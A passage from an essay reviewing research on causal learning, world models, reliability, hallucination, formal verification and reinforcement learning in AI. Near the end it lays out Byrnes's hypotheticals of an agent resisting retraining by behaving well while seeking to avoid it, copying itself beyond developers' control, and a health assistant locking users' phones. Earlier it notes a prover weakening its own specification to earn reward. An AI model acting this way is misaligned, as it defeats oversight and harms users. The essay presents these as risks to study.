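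Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to the set-up. The transformer had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no indication of which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. When they used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as in Newton's theory. The objective was prediction throughout, so a system trained to predict can learn the underlying law. However, a low prediction error didn't guarantee that the transformer had learned it, and the researchers who shortened its memory already knew Newton's laws.

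Evidence from the board game Othello is also mixed. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study in which a network trained to predict legal moves formed a representation of the board, and editing that representation changed its predictions to match. But when Vafa and colleagues adapted such models to new tasks, the models relied more on which moves were legal than on the full position. A network can therefore contain information about the state of the world without building on it when it learns something new.

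### What a capable agent must know

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it copes well with a large enough range of distribution shifts. These shifts are interventions on the environment, and the agent knows which one has occurred. The theorem covers decisions that don't affect the outcome the agent is trying to match, such as a diagnosis.

The proof works out the causal model from the agent's choices. In a simplified version, an agent has to guess whether $Y$ is 0 or 1 without seeing $X$ or $Y$. Somebody sets $X$ to 1, and $p$ is the unknown probability that $Y$ is then 1. To measure $p$, the experimenter sometimes sets $Y$ to 0 instead, with probability $q$. A good agent stops guessing 1 at the point where

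$$(1-q)\,p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the agent switches at $q = 4/9$, then $p$ is 0.9, which in Thomas's example means that $X$ causes $Y$. If the agent is indifferent at $q = 0$, then $p$ is 0.5 and setting $X$ makes no difference. For almost all tasks of this type, the best choices under every such mixture of interventions reveal the complete causal model of whatever affects the agent's success. If the agent makes small mistakes, the recovered model is slightly less accurate.

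The theorem supports the critics' claim that correlations alone aren't enough for robust intelligence. But it applies however the agent was trained, so a sufficiently robust language model would also have to contain a causal model. Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. The theorem also assumes that the agent is robust to interventions on every variable, including hidden ones, which is far more than most real tasks require.

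*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that can reach many goals in an unchanging environment. For example, an observer might want to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door. The observer lets the robot choose between opening the door at most $k$ times in its next ten pushes and opening it more than $k$ times. If each push works with probability 0.7, a competent robot prefers "more than 6" to "at most 6", but "at most 7" to "more than 7". The observer can infer from the switch at $k = 7$ that the probability is about 0.7.

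Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and $\hat P$ the estimate obtained from the agent's choices. If the agent reaches goals with up to $n$ steps at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, then

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.011 for goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model.

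The proof assumes that the environment is finite, has fixed rules and allows every state to be reached from every other, and that the agent observes all of it and doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes act at random. In an experiment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate world model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

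LeCun, Silver and Sutton can cite this result to support their view that general agents need world models. Defenders of the standard method can reply that any sufficiently general agent will acquire one, so nobody has to build it in. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

This kind of world model also contains less causal knowledge than an agent needs to be robust to distribution shifts. The model predicts what will follow each action, but if two variables change at the same time, the agent can plan perfectly without knowing which one affects the other. The agent needs to know this only if the environment changes. Success at many goals is therefore weaker evidence of causal understanding than success under many distribution shifts.

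### Learning from reports of experiments

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, argued in 2018 that networks trained to predict passively collected data can learn only associations. But passively collected data can include experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them in a scientific paper.

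In one experiment, an agent learned by imitating recordings of an expert working with systems of five variables. The expert set each variable in turn, noted the effects, and then chose the best way to raise a target variable. In the training systems, variable D never affected variable E. In the test systems, D strongly influenced E, and the agent discovered this and earned close to the maximum reward. It had learned from passive data how to experiment, but it still had to run its own experiments during the test.

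Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only on next-token prediction. They showed it four examples of experiments that identified which feature of an object, such as its colour or shape, mattered. Chinchilla could then identify a feature that had never been the right answer in those examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested a transformer that could not experiment. They generated 59,049 causal models of four variables each, described them in an artificial language, and trained the transformer to predict the next token. Some of the text contained noisy results of interventions, and the rest contained answers to counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different.

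For 1,000 of the causal models, the transformer saw only the intervention reports. It still answered counterfactual questions about them with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. In one example, the researchers edited the network's internal representation of a causal link, and its answers changed as they would have if the link itself had changed.

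This is strong evidence that a prediction objective does not rule out causal knowledge. But the conditions were very favourable, because the text described interventions in every causal model and included worked counterfactuals for the other 58,049.

### When correlations and experiments conflict

Ordinary text contains both reports of experiments and reports of observations, and the two may suggest opposite conclusions. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, people who take it may die at a higher rate than people who don't, even though it helps them.

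Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, created artificial worlds of this kind, in which raising $X$ raises $Y$ but a hidden factor makes them negatively correlated. A small transformer received four records from a world and had to predict the effect of setting $X$. When the records were all observations, increasing the share of interventional examples in training from 0 to 100% didn't improve its judgement of the direction. Xun then compared transformers trained and tested with different kinds of record, on the same 50 worlds:

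| Records supplied | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions on $X$ | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on $X$ only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The poor result with observations only is unsurprising, since observations alone don't determine the answer. The result with mixed records is more worrying, because the transformer often followed the correlation even when it had relevant experiments. It had learned to use experiments, but the observations interfered. When Xun deleted the observations from the transformer's input, it got the direction right in seven of nine worlds.

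These transformers had only about 26 million parameters and couldn't reason in words, so a large language model might do better. But size alone didn't help in Xun's experiments. A version with about a billion parameters, given only interventions, got the direction right in 14 worlds and predicted almost no effect in 33.

Recent large models also have trouble with causal questions. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that language models can use causal knowledge to evaluate public policies but fail when the right answer contradicts intuition. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models on causal questions about images. Adding constraints to the questions lowered average scores by 12.7 points on finding causal relations and by 22.3 points on predicting the results of interventions.

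Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 scored highest (64.6%), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.1%). These scores are hard to interpret, because the questions have no single right answer and another language model graded the responses. Half of the score depends on whether the response states each causal step clearly, rather than whether the step is true. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

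None of these tests can show whether the remaining errors come from a lack of interventions in training. People act on the world all their lives and still make mistakes when a correlation is striking or the right answer is counterintuitive.

### When actions reveal causes

An agent can observe the effects of its own actions, but those effects may not be enough to separate the variables behind them. Under Klindt and colleagues' theorem about JEPAs, each number in the representation can be a mixture of several hidden variables. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove in *I Act Therefore I Am* that sufficiently varied actions can remove this ambiguity.

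For example, suppose random disturbances of equal size (in suitable units) affect a car's speed and heading independently. The sum and difference of the two disturbances are then also uncorrelated, so a model could mistake these mixtures for the real variables. If pressing the accelerator then makes the speed more erratic but doesn't affect the heading, the sum and difference become correlated. Speed and heading still vary independently, so a model can use the change to tell which pair is real.

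For a world with $d$ hidden variables, the proof requires $2d+1$ actions that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. The system's observations must also be enough to determine the hidden state. If the training objective rewards good predictions and preserves information, each number in the best representation then corresponds to exactly one hidden variable, though the order and scale may differ.

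The experiments broadly agree with the theorem. In simulations, the average correlation between each learned number and its matching variable rose from 0.857 with five actions to 0.959 with fifty. The correlation fell from 0.958 to 0.531 as the researchers hid more of the observations. Identifying which variables affect which others was harder, and the best score was about 0.70 out of 1.

PLDM, an earlier JEPA, shows why good information about the state isn't enough. In one simulated environment, a decoder could recover almost all of the true state from PLDM's representation ($R^2 = 0.989$), but the representation mixed the variables together, so its average correlation with individual variables was only 0.485.

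Liu, Huang and Shi also trained their model on recordings of three kinds of robot and tested it on two others. Its forecasts 20 steps ahead still had an $R^2$ above 0.90, while two earlier JEPAs did much worse. The test compared the forecasts with the model's own encoding of later images, so it didn't directly measure how accurately the model predicted the robots' physical positions.

The model learned from recorded actions, so a system doesn't have to carry out the actions itself. But the theorem assumes that the actions are independent of the random disturbances, and in recordings of people they often aren't. If a driver brakes for a child the camera can't see yet, a model trained on the video might learn that braking makes children appear. An agent that chooses some of its actions at random avoids this problem, and so does a model that reads about a randomised trial.

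Acting also lets a system discover causes that nobody has described to it, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. This success doesn't show that prediction alone can teach a system cause and effect, though, because developers also train models like Astra with reinforcement learning.

### A matched comparison

A fair test would train three copies of the same system on the same simulated world, with equal amounts of data and compute. The first copy would only observe the world running without interference. The second would choose its own interventions and observe the results. The third would train on the second copy's records without choosing any actions itself. Researchers would then test how well each copy predicts the results of interventions that none of them had seen.

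Any advantage the reader had over the watcher would measure the value of interventional data, and any advantage the experimenter had over the reader would measure the value of choosing one's own experiments. Researchers should run the test both with and without letting the systems experiment before answering, because Lampinen and colleagues' agent depended on being able to do so. They should also vary the size of the systems and the complexity of the world. Xun's study is the closest to this test so far, but its transformers were small and never chose an experiment.

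If readers kept up with experimenters as the worlds became more complex, that would strongly support the view that text can teach causes wherever people have done the experiments. A gap that kept growing would instead support Silver and Sutton's case for learning from an agent's own experience. Researchers could run a similar test with language models by removing every report of an experiment in one narrow field from the pretraining data, leaving the observational studies in, and measuring how much of the lost causal knowledge a model recovers when it can run its own experiments.

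## Can statistical training be made reliable?

A system can know a lot about how the world works and still make careless mistakes. György and colleagues doubt that training for a low average error can remove them all, and their theorems on exact learning describe cases where it can't. Most users would accept some wrong answers on valid inputs, but they want a system that gets easy things right every time.

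### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants with different names, wording or pictures. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

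For the strict score, a model has to give 16 right answers, four to each question in a family. If it got $c$ of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A question's score is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of its four question scores. A model that makes one mistake in the family's 24 answers is right 96% of the time but scores 33%.

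| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers helps only with the second group. If a model is right five times in six, a majority vote over five independent answers is right about 96% of the time.

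Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning barely reduced them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its strict score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

The choice of questions makes the models look less reliable than they would be in everyday use, so the 86% is not an estimate of how they handle ordinary requests. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they filtered the variants in a similar way. Most of the 18 models came out later, so the researchers didn't pick the questions to defeat them. But different models tend to fail on the same questions, and in one family 15 of the 18 made errors on the same variant.

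The researchers also dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people solved. People got 80.3% of the questions right before this and other quality checks, and 90.8% of those that remained. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the same answers decided which questions stayed in. Even so, twelve of the models scored higher on one try. Nobody asked people to answer each question and its variants repeatedly. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone who was right 90.8% of the time would have only a 21% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row, though someone who has worked out an answer once would probably do much better. The exam is good evidence that models make mistakes that look absurd to people, but it doesn't show that people are more reliable overall.

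Scores are also rising fast. Claude Fable's strict score rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, and GPT Astra's from 83.4% in version 6 to 92.4% in version 6.2. These gains support the view that the standard method will keep making mistakes rarer, although outsiders can't tell what the laboratories changed.

### Why models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes make up facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper proves that pretraining pushes a model towards such errors even if everything in its training data is true.

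The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Let $V$ be the set of true statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The model can be used to judge statements by accepting those to which it assigns a probability above $1/|E|$. Half the statements in the test come from the training source, and half are random falsehoods.

1. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share $a$ of the falsehoods. The model gives each of these a probability above $1/|E|$, so it produces them with a total probability of at least $a$.
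2. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a share $b$ of the training statements. A calibrated model produces rejected statements about as often as they occur in the training source, so it puts a probability of about $b$ on them too. True statements can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because each has a probability of no more than $1/|E|$. The rest goes to falsehoods.
3. The model therefore produces falsehoods with a probability of nearly $a+b$ or more, while the judge's error rate on the test is $(a+b)/2$.

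The result is

$$\text{rate of falsehoods} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{judge's error rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated in this sense. Pretraining makes $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is also small, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model that misjudges 10% of such statements will therefore produce falsehoods at a rate of nearly 20% or higher.

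Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once.

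Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods are inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining, though many people have concluded that they are inevitable in general. A system could avoid them by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated, so the proof, which depends on good calibration, would not apply to it.

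*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the falsehoods that survive later training to the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper proposes that each question state a confidence target $t$, and that a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure gains 0.5 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure loses 1 point, so it does better to abstain.

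This would discourage bluffing, but only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, against 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't label correct answers for doubt or alternatives, so it is unclear whether models expressed doubt more often when they were wrong. Abstaining also isn't always enough, since a robot that admits it doesn't know what is in front of it still can't do its job.

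The definition of a falsehood matters too. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a new and correct theorem. The 2025 proof avoids this by separating true statements from false ones directly.

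### Checking answers instead of perfecting the model

A model doesn't have to be reliable if something else catches its mistakes. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of independent attempts, and a proof checker that never makes mistakes tests each one. After 460 attempts, the model has a 99% chance of having found a correct proof, and the checker will have rejected every false one.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one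 of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. A proof checker rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign. Experts need to read the other manuscripts, roughly 400 in all. The withdrawal rate is low, at three out of 722, but it includes only errors found within a day.

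The contrast between testing and proof is even clearer in software. Developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A 64-megabyte input can take more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ possible values, so fuzzing can test only a tiny fraction of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

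The project turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the programs crash. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A statistically trained model therefore produced guarantees that cover every input in a very large range, the standard that György and colleagues want learners themselves to meet.

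The guarantees are narrow, though. They cover 239 entry points in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They rule out crashes and failed checks but not wrong results in general, so an image converter that turned every photograph into a black square could pass. Eight days after Anthropic's results, Leip (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026) announced a machine-checked proof for a program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor. Both projects examined compiled code, so their proofs hold even if the compiler has bugs.

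Many tasks have no such verifier. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine should do, but no formula defines a comfortable seat. The question about the coffee mugs does have a definite answer, but a program can check a response only by interpreting the picture, which is the step where models fail.

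People can check many things that programs can't, but they are slow. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible security flaws in open-source projects. By May 22, 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8% of those. If the other 21,100 or so were equally accurate, about 1,900 of them would be false alarms, and nobody outside Anthropic had checked which.

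### Proofs of the wrong statement

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, explains that a correct proof is no use if its formal statement doesn't match the intended claim, and that a person has to read the statement to check that it does.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test of AI translators in which a false claim became provable when translated into Lean. The claim was that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$; the correct value is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The translator made $x$ a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the Lean version could be proved. The paper also cites an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level statements were valid code 89.5% of the time but faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

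People get specifications wrong as well. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs, and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Even a good specification covers only the part of a system that it describes. A formally verified cryptographic library gave wrong outputs because of a bug in a lower layer, according to Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the library's developer.

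Proof checking therefore helps most when the statement is much easier to review than the proof. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, fits on one line, but a specification for a hospital's booking system might run to hundreds of pages and still leave out something the nurses need. Letting the AI model write its own specification is risky, because a model rewarded for finished proofs can earn that reward more easily by weakening the statement it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which is a useful safeguard but relies on statistical testing again.

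### How much experience people and machines need

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100, also does well, and later has the better career. Models resemble the first student because developers train them on so many similar problems. Evolution may explain why people learn to see and move from so little data, but it had no chance to prepare them for mathematics and programming, which they also learn quickly. Sutskever therefore suspects that people have a better way of learning.

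The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training language models on little text, allows at most 100 million words, about what a child has heard by early adolescence. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 17 trillion tokens, which is roughly 130,000 times as many words, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. However, the model also learned several languages, a great deal of science and how to program, so the ratio greatly overstates how much more data it needs for any one skill.

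A trained model can need less experience than a person on new tasks, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. This counts against the broadest version of Sutskever's claim, though the model had already been trained on far more text than a person reads. Kelly and colleagues' exam offers some support for the comparison with the over-trained student. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. People make this mistake too. When four people were asked about an event that never happened, three answered with the name of a real treaty.

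### Evidence that could settle the question

Testing alone can establish a very low error rate only with a very large number of trials. After $n$ independent trials without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. To show that a system fails less than once in a million times, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure, on the same kinds of input the system will receive in use. AI companies handle far more requests than that, but they seldom find out which answers were wrong.

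A better version of Kelly and colleagues' exam would draw ordinary requests at random instead of selecting ones that models fail. People and several generations of models would answer each request and its variants repeatedly, with the same tools. If consistent failures became rarer as fast as average error fell, statistical training would be on course to be reliable for ordinary use. If average error kept falling but every generation failed the same easy questions, György and colleagues' case for a different training goal would be much stronger.

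Testing Sutskever's claim requires a skill that nobody has learned before, such as using a newly invented notation with its own rules. Researchers could give people and models the same lessons and count how many examples each needed before getting a thousand new cases right without error. They should repeat the test on models with different amounts of pretraining. If models with more pretraining needed steadily fewer examples and eventually matched people, more data could make up for a worse learning method. If extra pretraining stopped helping while models still needed many times more examples than people, the learning method would be the likely cause.

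## Do outside goals limit discovery, and does safety need them?

Even a system that learns reliably needs something to aim at. Stanley and Lehman think that fixing an ambitious goal in advance can hold back discovery. But if people stop setting a system's goals, they may lose some control over what it does.

In 2026, AI systems settled famous mathematical questions that people had posed, and some of their methods were new. It is less clear how much of this ability comes from training on externally set goals, and whether AI systems can also find questions and concepts that experts think are worth pursuing.

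### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In 2025, researchers disagreed over whether reinforcement learning with a verifier teaches a language model new ways to reason, or only makes it use existing ones more often. They mostly measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If its chance on each attempt is $p$, its chance of solving a problem in $k$ attempts is

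$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model, before reinforcement learning, has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. In 128 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving each one at least once. If reinforcement learning then makes the model always solve one problem and never the other, its pass@1 rises from 2% to 50%, but its pass@128 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On one mathematical benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that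 current reinforcement learning makes models more efficient at finding good solutions but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, however, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. When they required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. However, a much smaller model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks. Yue and colleagues had also checked some solutions by hand, and found that their base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved. They found the same pattern in programming, where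 lucky guesses rarely pass every test.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose 20% of the answers use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.42, so answers with sound reasoning score 0.48 above it on average, and the others score 0.12 below it. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because the model could already produce the sound reasoning. Making sound reasoning more common doesn't guarantee good explanations, though. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding answers alone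 doesn't ensure that a model's stated reasoning affects its answer.

If every answer in a group is wrong, they all score the group's average and the model learns nothing from the reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this by giving partial credit. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each puzzle in one family and solved none of them. The researchers first rewarded it for the share of tests that each program passed, then only for programs that passed them all. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

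This counts against the claim that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. But the trained models did badly on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that accuracy on such problems in mathematics stayed near zero in most settings.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, counted the questions that models gained and lost the ability to solve after reinforcement learning. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model had never solved in at least 1,024 attempts, but it no longer solved 175 that the base model could.

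### What the 2026 experiments add

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the question has no answer until someone specifies what the base model can already do. Qu taught three small language models two operations on strings of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so using both in turn changes 12345 to 23451 and then to 53451. The models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that combined them.

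After reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero. The third reached 48%, apparently because it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems beforehand. When Qu first showed the models 100 worked combinations, all three had some success before reinforcement learning and improved a great deal during it. Even when the models knew the parts of a solution, they had to put them together at least occasionally before reward could help.

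A little teaching can therefore make a large difference. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, then applied reinforcement learning. They did this for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

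Models that learn to combine skills can also handle longer combinations than they trained on. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% when trained on single problems.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that a few token choices can account for most of the gain from reinforcement learning. They let a base model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens, yet recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so the substitutions kept more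 of the base model's variety.

A few changed tokens can still matter a lot, since each one affects everything the model writes afterwards. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 decisions and a base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting them all right is $2^{-1000}$, which is effectively zero. If training raises its success on each decision to 99.9%, the chance becomes 37%. Training has made the proof feasible just by making the model more reliable at decisions it could already get right. For long pieces of work, there is therefore little practical difference between strengthening old abilities and adding new ones.

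These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than the leading laboratories use. They support Stanley and Lehman's point that a distant goal gives little guidance when every attempt fails. But people who knew what partial success looked like overcame this problem by giving the models partial credit or a few examples, without giving up the goal.

### New questions and concepts

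AlphaGo found strategies that were new to experts even though its goal was fixed, and Silver and Sutton note that its successor AlphaZero changed how people play chess and Go. Finding something valuable when nobody has defined what winning means is a harder test.

*PatternMiner* (2026) describes a system that proposes and settles mathematical conjectures. It trains small neural networks on examples, works out what patterns they have learned, and uses a language model to turn the patterns into conjectures. It then looks for counterexamples, which it uses to refine the conjectures and train the next network. One of its results, a new inequality, settles two conjectures that other mathematicians had posed. This is good evidence that the system can do useful mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can choose which questions are worth studying, because people had already decided that those two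 mattered. The work appeared in November 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to build on the system's own conjectures.

According to *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026), most earlier systems had the narrower aim of finding mathematical objects, such as counterexamples, rather than picking important problems. Researchers have also begun to train models for this kind of judgement. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) presents a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. Three language models judged the ideas in its case studies, so the results reflect other models' ratings and don't show whether scientists would find the ideas worth pursuing.

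This is the verifier gap that Cao and Yang describe. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, calls finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but offers no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can do it. The evidence that AI can answer hard questions is much stronger than the evidence that it can ask good ones, partly because answers are much easier to check.

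### Byrnes's argument about reward and care

Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable agents will probably learn mainly from experience and need long-term goals. But he argues that rewards taken from the environment or from users' feedback won't necessarily produce an agent that cares about people.

An agent can learn to predict what will upset someone without caring whether it happens, much as a hunter can predict what a deer will do. Most people do care, and Byrnes thinks this is because the human brain's reward system makes kindness and fitting in feel good in themselves. Nobody knows how to write that into an AI system's reward. Language models get some protection from pretraining, since a model that imitates human writing also picks up ordinary human decency. An agent that learned everything from reward would lack this protection, so the worry applies most directly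 to Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, which Huang and Lin say uses no human data.

The earlier example of a health assistant shows how a sensible-looking reward can go wrong. Suppose the assistant generates a third plan that locks the user's phone each day until they have walked far enough, then locks it again at bedtime. The plan lowers the user's resting heart rate by 3 beats per minute and adds an hour of sleep and 6,000 steps. It beats both earlier plans on all three measures, so it gets the highest reward for any positive weights based on the user's feedback.

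Silver and Sutton could reply that the user would complain and that the reward could take complaints into account. Byrnes answers that patches like this leave other harmful plans open, such as making it harder for the user to complain. If every reward function that the feedback can select is dangerous when a powerful planner pursues it, a better way of choosing between them won't make the assistant safe.

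Even a good reward function might not be enough to make an agent safe. An agent compares plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. The actual reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to a computer its developers don't control.

Developers now deal with bad behaviour by changing the reward and retraining the agent. Byrnes expects this to keep working until agents can plan well enough to foresee the retraining. An agent might then treat retraining as an obstacle and behave well while it looked for a way to avoid it.

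### Silver and Sutton's safety case

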